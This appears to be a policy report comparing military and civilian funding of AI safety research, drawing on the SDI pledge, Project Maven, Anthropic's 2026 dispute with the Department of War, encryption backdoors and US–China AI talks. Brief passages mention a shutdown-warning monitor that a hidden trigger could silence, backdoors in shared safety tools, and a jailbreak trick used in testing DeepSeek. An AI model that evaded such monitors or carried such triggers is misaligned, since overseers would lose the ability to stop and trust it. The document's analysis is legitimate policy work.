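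These were informed guesses based on anecdotes. The panel avoided asking scientists more widely because it feared raising false hopes. Its proposals would help a physicist who was tired of paperwork or embarrassed by an exaggerated military justification, but not one who objected to the war. AI Forge departs from two of the panel's main recommendations because its projects last one year and its list of problems is drawn from military and intelligence needs.

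### The missile-defence pledge

The largest organised refusal came a decade later. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), called "Star Wars" by critics, a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. In June 1985 David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund began circulating a pledge among Cornell faculty, and physicists at the University of Illinois started a similar one. In a version on the American Physical Society's website, signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

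They thought the programme was dangerous and would not work. They also had reason to refuse its money for harmless research, because officials wanted prestigious universities to take part in order to impress Congress. David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, told Physics Today that no disclaimer could cancel the "implicit scientific endorsement" in every application for funding. The neuroscientist Steve Potter later refused military grants because he, too, worried about lending a sponsor respectability.

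The pledge spread quickly among physicists. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physics faculty had signed by the end of September 1985. At Princeton, 75% of the physics faculty and 60% of the mathematics faculty signed, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*. By May 1986 the organisers had signatures from 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. By autumn 1986 nearly 60% of the combined faculty of 20 top-ranked physics departments had signed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*.

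SDI officials said they did not miss those who refused. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' stirs debate at colleges* reports that academic scientists had sent in close to 2,000 applications by August 1985, and that officials saw no effect on their ability to attract top talent. That count dates from the pledge's first summer, before most signers had joined, so it does not measure the boycott's later effect. But the programme needed few of the people who refused. An SDI official pointed out in 1986 that very little of its research was basic and that only a small share of engineers had signed. Even at Cornell, where the pledge began, the head of electrical engineering estimated that a fifth to a quarter of the faculty were interested in SDI contracts. They worked mostly on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams, all useful for missile defence.

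John Kogut, one of the Illinois organisers, wanted to slow SDI's growth so that Congress would have time to reconsider it. For that purpose, the signatures mattered more than the unfilled laboratory positions, but their influence on Congress is hard to separate from that of everything else said about the programme.

The pledge also overstated how much physicists disliked the research itself. A polling firm interviewed 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's directory. They opposed deploying SDI systems by 62% to 23% but favoured basic laboratory research on them by 77% to 21%. Many evidently thought somebody should do the research, even if they would not do it themselves.

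A boycott can also limit other people's choices. Jack Ruina, an MIT engineer and former ARPA director, shared the organisers' concern about SDI's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged extreme caution about restraining university research or pressuring colleagues. Some opponents at Cornell first wanted to ban SDI research from campus, then dropped the idea. A ban would have excluded colleagues who disagreed, whereas a pledge leaves them free to do the research, at least formally. A graduate student has less freedom than this suggests, whether the student's professor signs the pledge or takes the money.

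### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Department of Defense started Project Maven to develop software that finds and classifies objects in images, and Google won an 18-month contract to work on it. Thousands of employees signed a letter in 2018 saying that "Google should not be in the business of war", and several resigned. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract or let its AI support weapons. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) contrasts this with Microsoft, where employees also protested against a military contract that year but the company kept its bid in and won.

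Google's refusal did not last. In February 2025 the company removed the promise about weapons from its published AI principles, and that July it accepted one of the Pentagon's AI contracts worth up to $200 million. By June 2026 the Department of War was testing Google's models for use on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Employees had changed their managers' decision, but later managers reversed it. A professor who turns down a grant has more lasting control because nobody else can accept it on her behalf.

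### What AI professionals thought in 2020

Protests attract the people with the strongest opinions, so Aiken, Kagan and Page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed a random sample. Between March and May 2020 they emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies, and 160 replied. Of the 140 who said how they felt about working on an AI project funded by a Department of Defense grant or contract, 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative.

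Respondents' willingness to take part depended heavily on the purpose of the work. In an experiment, the researchers described one of several imaginary contracts to each respondent and asked how willing they would be to work on it. Of those asked about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing, compared with 42% of those asked about using augmented-reality headsets to make soldiers more effective in American combat operations. These groups were small (about 18 of 21 people and 8 of 19 were willing), but the overall gap between humanitarian and battlefield projects was unlikely to be due to chance.

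When asked what would make them more willing to take part, most of the 133 people who answered chose funding for basic research only. Fewer chose reduced publication restrictions, which suggests that open licences and a right to publish would persuade fewer people than a change in the purpose of the work. The drawback respondents most often chose from a list was discomfort with how the department might use what they built.

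A defence-funded safety project can be both basic research and battlefield research. DARPA's CLARA programme is open, unclassified basic research (category 6.1), but its manager illustrates it with a network for finding and striking targets. The survey suggests that many AI professionals would respond quite differently to those two descriptions of it.

The survey's 4% response rate is a serious weakness, although removing references to defence from a trial invitation did not change it. The survey also covered company employees, not academics. Respondents answered before modern chatbots, before the Department of War's 2026 strategy of moving fast, and before the department's dispute with Anthropic. Any of these could have changed their minds in either direction.

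### Citizenship, clearances and foreign ties

The number of people the rules exclude depends mostly on the type of award. Researchers need a security clearance to see classified information, and the government rarely gives one to non-citizens, and only after an investigation that covers their finances and foreign contacts. Export rules can also deny foreign students access to controlled technology in unclassified projects. DARPA's awards for fundamental research have no citizenship requirement, but AI Forge, which also funds only fundamental research, requires lead researchers to be citizens or permanent residents.

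Foreign collaborators can also be an obstacle to funding, even for an American citizen. Section 1286 of the 2019 defence authorisation act led the department to publish a list of foreign institutions that it thinks could exploit American research. The list includes Chinese, Russian and Iranian institutions, though most of the publicity concerns China. The department cannot pay for fundamental research done in collaboration with any listed institution, and researchers must disclose their affiliations with them.

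In August 2026 the department told 30 universities, including MIT, Berkeley, Harvard and Cornell, to immediately audit their ties to listed institutions. On 19 October, Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon threatens universities that have ties to 'foreign entities of concern'*, officials announced that the universities had taken more than 80 actions to end relationships and that the department considered every tie to a listed institution resolved. The department did not announce that any of the 30 would lose funding, but Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, hinted at further audits and warned that taxpayers would not support universities whose partnerships put the military or the country's technological lead at risk.

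Universities ended some relationships with institutions that are not on the list. The department called these terminations "precautionary" and praised seven universities for going beyond what was necessary. So in practice the restrictions on collaboration extend beyond the list, and cautious administrators have a reason to extend them further.

The pressure also affects people who have never applied for defence money. The legal ban applies to projects the department funds, but the auditors looked at the whole university's academic, financial and research connections. Suppose an alignment researcher with an NSF grant works with a laboratory in Beijing while a colleague in engineering has a Navy contract. The university may ask the alignment researcher to end her collaboration to protect her colleague's funding.

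### Vetting by software

The Pentagon vets what researchers disclose, but its inspector general found that it had two people overseeing this work for 27,000 research awards. The department now plans to screen academics with software, including AI (Sternstein, 2026, *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties*).

The rules require more judgment than checking names against a list. Writing a paper with a scientist in China is not enough to disqualify an American researcher. Officials have to look at the researcher's outside funding and positions, when they began and what they involved. Software that classified a published AI safety study as a secret technology transfer would wrongly flag the researcher.

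If serious undisclosed ties are rare, even a fairly accurate tool would mostly flag harmless awards. If 1% of the 27,000 awards, or 270, involved such a tie, and the software caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would find 243 real cases and raise about 1,340 false alarms. Roughly 85% of the flagged awards would be harmless. If analysts examine each flagged award carefully, the harmless ones will only be delayed. If analysts are as short of time as before, some innocent researchers will lose their grants, and others will stop applying.

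Academics have a recent reason to fear this. Under the China Initiative, which began in the first Trump administration, prosecutors charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and later dropped nearly all the charges. David Cattler, who until September 2025 led the agency that investigates people for security clearances, told Sternstein that automated tools are very useful for finding patterns in large amounts of data, but that human analysts should assess context and intent.

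Civilian agencies have started similar screening. *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Department of Transportation uses AI to look for links between applicants for research grants and foreign adversaries. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 also requires every federal research agency, including NSF, to bar members of foreign recruitment programmes that the law defines as malign. An applicant with close ties to a Chinese university can therefore expect questions from civilian funders too. Defence funders still exclude more people, because they have the Section 1286 ban and can require clearances.

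### When refusal leads to exclusion

A researcher or company that refuses one condition can lose much more than one award. During the SDI dispute, Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told senators that he did not want to fund anyone "outspoken in his rejection of department aims, even for basic research". A physicist who signed the pledge therefore had reason to worry about being denied a Navy grant for unrelated work.

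The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War is a much larger example. Anthropic's contract with the department prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, gives the sequence:

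- On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new language, and on 26 February it refused.
- On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk.
- On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

President Trump had already told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to O'Brien and Toropin (2026).

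Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, defended the government's position, arguing that elected leaders, not company executives, should regulate the military, and that even a ban on targeting civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian. Wiblin (2026), who supports Anthropic, accepts that this could be a reason to end the contract and buy from someone else, but he objects to the supply chain label, which could drive away other companies that do business with the government.

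Courts have disagreed about whether the department acted lawfully. It had used two legal powers, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found ample support for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk of the kind the law covers. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and 17 former officials from both parties backed the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent (2026) in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*. The court had not decided by 20 November,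 when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

All of this concerns a purchase, in which the department wanted no limits on how it could use the product. A university with a research grant supplies findings and usually has no say over how they are used. The law behind the Washington ruling also deals with procurement, so it is weak evidence of how the department would treat a professor who turned down a grant. She would normally lose only that grant.

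The dispute could still affect safety research. The designation restricts contractors' use of Claude in work for the department. If officials applied the same restriction to research awards, a team with defence money could not test its methods on one of the leading families of models, while a team with NSF money could. The dispute may also discourage researchers who were undecided about taking military money. Those who want to attach conditions to it have now seen the department respond to a supplier's conditions with a penalty, not just a refusal.

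### What is left of 1,000 researchers

A rough calculation for 1,000 AI researchers in the United States shows when refusal matters more than exclusion. In the Georgetown survey, 81% of those who gave their citizenship were Americans, and about 23% felt negative about defence-funded work. The calculation assumes that everyone who felt negative would refuse, and that citizens and non-citizens refuse at the same rate. For basic research, it assumes that about half of the refusers change their minds, which leaves 12% refusing. For a battlefield project, it uses the 42% who were willing in the experiment. The last row assumes that half of the researchers are not citizens, because university laboratories probably have a larger share of foreign researchers than the companies in the survey.

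| Project | Excluded by the rules | Eligible but refuse | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research, any nationality | 0 | 120 | 880 |
| Citizens only, purpose not stated | 190 | 186 | 624 |
| Citizens only, battlefield use | 190 | 470 | 340 |
| Citizens only, purpose not stated, university researchers | 500 | 115 | 385 |

The first project loses few people, and vetting would have to reject more than a tenth of applicants before it removed as many people as refusal does. Refusal reduces participation most in the battlefield project, while exclusion reduces it most at universities, where a citizens-only rule removes more than four times as many people as refusal does. An agency that wanted more academics would therefore gain more by opening a project to foreign researchers than by persuading Americans who refuse to join.

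The accuracy of these numbers depends on the assumptions behind them. Researchers who feel negative about military money sometimes take it when they have students to pay, and those who feel neutral sometimes decline it. The rules also depend on citizenship rather than birthplace, and many people born abroad have become US citizens, so counting everyone born abroad as shut out would overstate the loss.

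A programme with 20 grants could easily fill its places from the 340 researchers in the third row, but it would have fewer good ideas to choose from than with the original 1,000. If ten of the 1,000 would each have noticed a different dangerous flaw in a model, on average only three or four of those ten would be left.

### Whether those who remain are different

That average assumes that the people who leave are a random sample, but they differ in outlook from those who stay. In the Georgetown survey, half of those who felt positive about defence-funded work counted advancing the department's mission as a personal benefit, and none of those who felt negative did. A greater threat from foreign adversaries would have made 40% of the positive group more willing to take part, but only 9% of the negative group. People with more trust in political institutions also felt more positive.

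People who had worked directly on defence projects were even more positive. This may be because sympathetic people are more likely to take such jobs, or because the work makes them more sympathetic, as Benjamin Kuipers feared. The survey was taken at a single point in time, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A researcher's view of the Pentagon should not affect whether she can prove a theorem about neural networks, so for some safety problems it hardly matters who refuses defence funding. It matters more when researchers have to imagine what could go wrong. Someone uneasy about how armed forces use AI is more likely to ask what a targeting system does to bystanders, or what happens if a commander gives it a criminal order. If most such people refuse, a defence-funded team may test thoroughly for failures that endanger soldiers and overlook those that endanger everyone else.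 Hugh Gusterson predicted a similar bias in the Pentagon's social science.

Differences in skill are harder to establish. The SDI pledge attracted Nobel laureates and most of the faculty at the top physics departments, and opposition in the random poll was strongest among physicists who said they knew most about the programme. But a famous particle physicist may not be good at building sensors, and people who dislike a programme may overrate their knowledge of it. SDI officials said they had lost no talent, though they had an obvious reason to say so. Nobody appears to have studied whether the boycott affected the quality of SDI's work.

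Exclusion by nationality, by contrast, removes enthusiasts and sceptics alike, so it need not change the balance of opinion about the military. But it also removes people who read Chinese research in the original, know the laboratories that produced it and could tell an American team when it is repeating someone else's mistake. The Section 1286 rules can cut off the same knowledge even when the researcher is a citizen, because they target the collaboration itself.

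A defence agency could partly make up for the researchers it lacks by releasing a finished safety tool and paying outsiders to look for faults in it. A civilian body would choose the outsiders and handle the money. Some people who would never join a military project might agree to this, since their job would be to find the project's mistakes. Others would still see it as helping the military build a better weapon.

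## Trust and cooperation between countries

An AI accident in one country can harm people in others, so an American safety method does more good if people elsewhere are willing to use it. They may be less willing if the American military paid for it. Nobody appears to have measured this effect in AI safety, but the histories of encryption, nuclear weapons and spaceflight give some idea of when rivals accept each other's protective technology.

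### What a rival has to judge

An AI Forge team might build a tool that warns when a model is about to ignore an order to stop. Before installing it, a Chinese power company's engineers would have to judge whether the tool works and whether someone has hidden anything in it, such as a signal that silences the warning. If they later improved the tool, Chinese officials would have to decide whether publishing the improvements would help American weapons.

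The funder hardly affects the first judgment, because the engineers can test the tool on their own models. It affects the second much more, since no ordinary test can rule out a trigger the testers don't know about. It also affects the third, because DARPA openly says it wants the research for national security. But Chinese officials would face that problem even if NSF had funded the research, since the Pentagon can use any improvement Chinese researchers publish.

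A small loss of trust can be enough to make the company reject the tool, especially where a failure would be expensive. If the tool would prevent 10 million yuan of damage but a hidden flaw would cost the company 1 billion, installing it makes sense only when the engineers put the chance of such a flaw below 1%. If they learn that a defence agency paid for the tool and raise their estimate from 0.5% to 2%, they should turn it down. A hospital that would get the same benefit but lose only 20 million yuan from the flaw should install the tool at either estimate.

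### Codes from a military agency

Encryption gives the most direct evidence, because the NSA belongs to the Department of Defense and has often helped to design codes for civilians. In the 1970s it advised on the Data Encryption Standard, which IBM designed and the government's civilian standards bureau published. Cryptographers noticed unexplained changes to the code's central tables, and many suspected a secret weakness. Around 1990 academics discovered a powerful new way to attack such codes and found that the tables resisted it well, so the changes had made the code stronger. However, the standard's keys were short, and by 1998 a purpose-built machine could find one in days.

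The next such suspicion was better founded. In 2006 the bureau's successor, NIST, published an NSA-written method for generating random numbers. A year later two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen the method's constants might be able to predict its output, and so break codes that relied on it. Leaked NSA documents strengthened the suspicion in 2013, and NIST then withdrew its support for the method. Publication by a civilian agency had not protected the method's users.

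In 2013 the NSA published two new encryption algorithms for small devices, Simon and Speck, and proposed them as international standards. Experts from several American allies, including Germany and Japan, worried that the NSA was promoting algorithms it knew how to break. The NSA dropped the weaker versions, but in 2018 the international standards committee refused to adopt the rest, although nobody had publicly shown that either algorithm contained a hidden flaw.

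Foreign scientists, even in friendly countries, sometimes reject a protective technology because of who made it. This is weaker evidence about DARPA than about the NSA, which breaks codes and had apparently abused experts' trust. But the sponsors of AI Forge include Cyber Command and intelligence agencies, and a foreign engineer may not distinguish among them.

### When nuclear rivals shared safety devices

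In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied when the United States shares technology that makes other countries' nuclear weapons safer. One of his main examples is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. A country has good reason to want its enemy to have these locks, because it could be the target of an unauthorised launch. But explaining how they work can reveal weapons secrets, and an enemy that feels safer may keep its weapons more ready for use.

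The United States shared the idea with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. A Pentagon official described the locks in a public speech in December 1962, weeks after the Cuban missile crisis. The early locks were simple, and Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that American officials could explain them without revealing sensitive information about weapons.

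By the 1990s the locks were part of a warhead's internal design, which made them much harder to explain safely. The United States did not share them with China in that decade. After the attacks of September 2001 it gave Pakistan training and equipment for guarding its weapons, but again withheld the locks. Pakistani officials, for their part, feared that an American device might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

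In the 1990s, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together for years to protect plutonium and uranium in Russia from theft. Engineers had to visit storage sites, install equipment and teach guards and accountants to use it, not just share a description of it.

Ding explains these differences by how complicated the technology was and how well the two countries' scientists knew each other. A country can share a simple device with an enemy by describing the general idea, but a complex one also requires practical know-how that nobody can fully write down, so experts from both sides must work together closely. They have to learn how to help without giving away secrets, and governments allow this more readily when the scientists already trust each other. Some American and Russian weapons scientists had built such trust in 1988, when each side measured an underground nuclear explosion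 at the other's test site.

The four cases count against a simple rule that rivals accept only civilian work. Weapons laboratories developed the locks and ran the successful programme in Russia, and a scientist who had never worked on nuclear weapons would have had little to offer the people guarding them. But four cases cannot settle the matter, since they differed in other ways too. Russia was poor and wanted help after the Soviet collapse, Pakistan was outside the main nuclear treaty, and an American spying scandal damaged relations with China in the late 1990s.

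In AI safety, a published description of how a monitor works resembles the first locks, because a rival laboratory can use it to build its own version. Making the monitor reliable inside an unreleased model is more like the later work in Russia, because engineers from both countries might have to examine the model together. An open licence or a civilian grant would not be enough to give them that access.

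Contact between scientists can also lapse. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls that the United States and China began scientific cooperation after their political opening in the early 1970s, when China was behind and eager to learn. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. But rivalry has since "derailed official engagement" on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. In July 2026, NTI helped bring experts from both countries to the centre for unofficial talks.

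### NASA and its two rivals

When Congress founded NASA in 1958, it put most of the American space programme under a civilian agency and left military projects to the Department of Defense. In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz. NASA's civilian status made the mission easier to arrange, because neither government had to approve a joint project between its air force and the enemy's. The Soviet Union also worked through a civilian body, its Academy of Sciences, although the organisation that built Soyuz belonged to the missile industry.

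Engineers on the joint Apollo-Soyuz flight limited what each side had to reveal by designing a docking system with matching halves, so that each country could build its own half to an agreed specification. The Apollo crew breathed almost pure oxygen at low pressure, while the Soyuz crew breathed ordinary air, so NASA built an airlock between the two craft. The Americans also wanted to know why three cosmonauts had died in a Soyuz in 1971, and Soviet engineers explained the failure to them as part of making the joint flight safe.

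NASA's civilian status did not protect American-Soviet space cooperation when relations worsened. President Reagan let the main space agreement expire in 1982 in protest at martial law in Poland. American and Russian crews began flying together regularly only after a new agreement in 1987 and the end of the Cold War.

Cooperation with China has been much harder. Since 2011 a clause in American spending laws, known as the Wolf Amendment, has barred NASA from using its money to work bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies. Exceptions are allowed only if Congress authorises a project or if NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that it carries no risk of passing on technology that matters for national security. NASA used this exception in 2023 to let American scientists apply to study Moon rocks that a Chinese probe had brought back.

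Frank Wolf, the congressman behind the clause restricting NASA's cooperation with China, objected to China's human rights record and to its army's control of the space programme. NASA's civilian status addressed neither objection. Civilian funding on one side therefore does little for cooperation if politicians think the partner on the other side works for an army. AI researchers could face the same problem, since Congress could pass a similar clause for the NSF.

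### Civilian rules in Europe, Japan and China

Some governments and universities have rules that separate civilian from military research. In one of the clearest examples, the European Union requires its main research programme, Horizon Europe, to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". Horizon Europe has a budget of about €95 billion for 2021–2027, and a separate, much smaller fund pays for defence research. The rule applies to the purpose of a project and does not restrict who can use its results.

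In July 2025 the European Commission proposed to open the next programme, which starts in 2028, to dual-use projects. National governments and the European Parliament have to agree on the final rules. Supporters think it has become too risky to keep civilian and military research apart while Russia is fighting in Ukraine. Opponents fear that universities will face more security checks and lose foreign partners.

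In Japan, the division between military and civilian research rests on scientists' own statements. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's researchers, rejected research for war in 1950 and again in 1967. In 2015 the defence ministry started a fund for basic research with possible military uses. The council responded in 2017 by reaffirming its earlier statements. It objected that ministry officials would supervise the progress of projects, and urged universities to screen applications.

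The funding grew from 300 million yen in the first year to 11 billion in 2017, but applications from universities fell from 58 in 2015 to 12 in 2018. Larger sums evidently did not persuade Japanese scientists to apply, even though the ministry promised they could publish. Applications have since recovered. In 2022 the council's president said that a simple division between civilian and dual-use research was no longer practical. Under a law passed in 2025, the council was due to leave the government and become a separate corporation in October 2026.

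About 70 German universities have "civil clauses", which commit them to research for peaceful or civilian purposes. Most are promises by the universities themselves, though some states have also put them into law. The University of Bremen adopted one of the first in 1986. In 2024, Bavaria passed a law that forbids universities to have such clauses.

Some German researchers want to move civilian safety methods into defence. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), of the Munich research institute fortiss, argue in *Software-Defined Defence* that engineers have already proved many useful methods in cars, factories and power networks. Their list includes research on robust machine learning, on measuring a model's uncertainty and on explaining its decisions, all of which are AI safety subjects. They want researchers to find out what these methods still need to work against an enemy. The institute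 offers itself as a partner for this work, so it has an interest in the answer. Even so, the paper shows why a foreign government might discount a civilian label, since researchers developed these methods without any military purpose and they became candidates for military use a few years later.

Under China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in the mid-2010s, companies and universities are supposed to share technology, people and laboratories with the armed forces. In practice many barriers remain, and most Chinese AI researchers do not work for the military. But American officials find it hard to tell which ones do, and the Pentagon's list of foreign institutions under Section 1286 is partly a response to this.

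China's army can benefit from foreign research without a partnership. In 2024, news reports described a military tool that researchers at China's top military academy had built on Llama, a language model that Meta had released for anyone to download, although its licence prohibited military use. The academy could also obtain an American safety tool released under an open licence, whether DARPA or NSF had funded it.

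Civilian rules can still help build trust inside a country, as the Japanese applications suggest, and they give foreign scientists one less reason to refuse a joint project. They reassure a rival government much less, because they do not control how the results are used.

### From "safety" to "security"

Britain and the United States both renamed their AI testing bodies in 2025. In February the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The British government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, and work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new duties included assessing rival countries' AI systems and opposing foreign rules that the US government considered too burdensome for American companies.

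Neither body moved into a defence ministry. After the name change, the British institute launched the Alignment Project, and scientists from dozens of countries applied. The word "security" evidently did not put them off, although the money may have mattered more to them than the name.

CAISI's new duties are a bigger obstacle to trust than its name. In September 2025 it published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models tested complied with 8%. The commerce secretary used the findings to warn against relying on foreign AI. Chinese readers had good reason to wonder whether CAISI would have publicised the opposite result as eagerly.

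But others could check CAISI's findings. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so a laboratory in Beijing or Singapore could run similar tests and see whether the gap was real. This kind of checking is a better protection than a civilian funder. It would not have been possible with a closed American model, which outsiders can test only on the company's terms.

The two institutes also belong to an international network, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It too has dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, from Kenya and Singapore to the European Union. They met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice in testing.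 Countries with quite different views on regulation can agree on how to run a test. But China is not a member, so the network has mostly made it easier for friendly governments to trust one another's results.

### American and Chinese talks in 2026

The American and Chinese governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, the two countries agreed to start a new round of safety talks. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials valued the talks because they could reveal China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may help win support for the talks in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say less.

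On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in New York and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials kept export controls on chips out of the discussion. That may have helped, because the two sides could discuss accidents without first settling their largest dispute about AI. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes how American accusations that China had stolen AI technology added to the mistrust between the two countries.

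The presidents approved the alert channel at a summit in Washington later that week. They kept it separate from a planned memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two governments did not agree on what to call the subject. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and China announcing an AI dialogue. This difference, though harmless in a press release, would cause problems in a rule about which incidents to report.

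Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. A week later, there was still no public account of who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

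The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The disputes over chips and export controls continued, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

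These talks are weak evidence for either funding channel. A civilian department led them for the United States, but they covered incidents and testing, not who should pay for research. They do suggest that rivals can begin with modest exchanges while they distrust each other. It will be harder for a government to report an accident in a system it would rather not discuss.

### Which safety subjects rivals could share

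Bucknall and his co-authors tried to work out which technical subjects the United States and China could safely work on together. They identify four dangers of sharing:

- The research may make AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways.
- It may help the rival catch up or get ahead.
- It may expose secrets about other important technology.
- It may give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

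They then apply these to four areas of work. The table gives an example of each and one of the main problems.

| Area | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's equipment and security |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Countries may push for standards that favour their own companies |
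| Infrastructure | Sharing computers and software for safety research | A partner may use them for something harmful |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon | The tests may reveal sensitive knowledge about weapons |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise governments to give up on sharing infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, and verification can be limited to agreed facts. They compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries photographed one another's territory from the air with sensors of an agreed resolution. To guard against backdoors, they suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

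The paper's 22 authors work at institutions in North America and Europe, so it reflects Western concerns better than Chinese ones. It does not rate alignment or interpretability, which AI Forge and the Alignment Project mainly fund. Both would probably get middling ratings. A method for detecting deception reveals no state secrets, but methods that make a model follow instructions better also make it more useful, as training on human feedback did.

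The funder has little effect on the first two dangers, because a method makes models equally capable whoever paid for it. The funder matters more for the other two, leaked secrets and backdoors. A team that tests its tool on military systems has more secrets that could leak, and a rival has more reason to look for a backdoor in software that an army paid for. A defence agency can reduce the fear of backdoors by requiring open code, and the risk to secrets by barring classified data. AI Forge already has similar terms. Making such a project truly joint would be harder, because Section 1286 rules out some Chinese partners.

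University scientists have cooperated more easily than governments. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the leading source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most of the Americans' papers had no foreign co-author. These partnerships are the strongest practical argument for civilian funding, because an NSF grant allows more of them than military funding does. Ding's cases suggest that such personal contacts become valuable when governments later want help with a complicated problem.

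### Who can make promises about military AI

Supporters of the defence channel reply that a civilian agency such as NSF, which has no weapons, can never settle the most dangerous questions between rivals. If the United States promises that no AI system will fire without a person's approval, the Department of War has to change its orders, train its officers and allow some form of inspection. Chinese negotiators would want to hear the promise from the people who command the weapons.

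Two agreements from the same week in 1972 support this division of work. On 24 May the American and Soviet leaders signed the space agreement that led to the Apollo–Soyuz flight, and NASA, a civilian agency, carried out the American part. The next day the head of the Soviet navy and the US Navy secretary signed an agreement to prevent incidents at sea. Their ships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The navies promised not to simulate attacks by aiming guns and missile launchers at passing vessels, and their officers met every year to discuss violations. NASA could not have made that promise, and the naval officers knew exactly which manoeuvres were dangerous.

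But this is an argument for including soldiers in negotiations, and it is much less relevant to who should pay for research beforehand. Heads of government also have to approve any serious limit on weapons, and presidents made the 2024 and 2026 statements on human control, neither of which is a treaty with inspections. Someone still has to invent a way to verify human control, because satellite images can show missile silos but not whether an officer really considered a target or simply pressed a button when the software prompted him.

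Civilians have done this kind of work before governments were ready to. In 1986 an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to place earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site to help show whether a test ban could be verified. The two governments' weapons scientists followed with a joint experiment in 1988. They measured an explosion from inside the test site, which the civilians could not have done, but the civilians could start sooner because they did not have to wait for the two militaries to trust each other.
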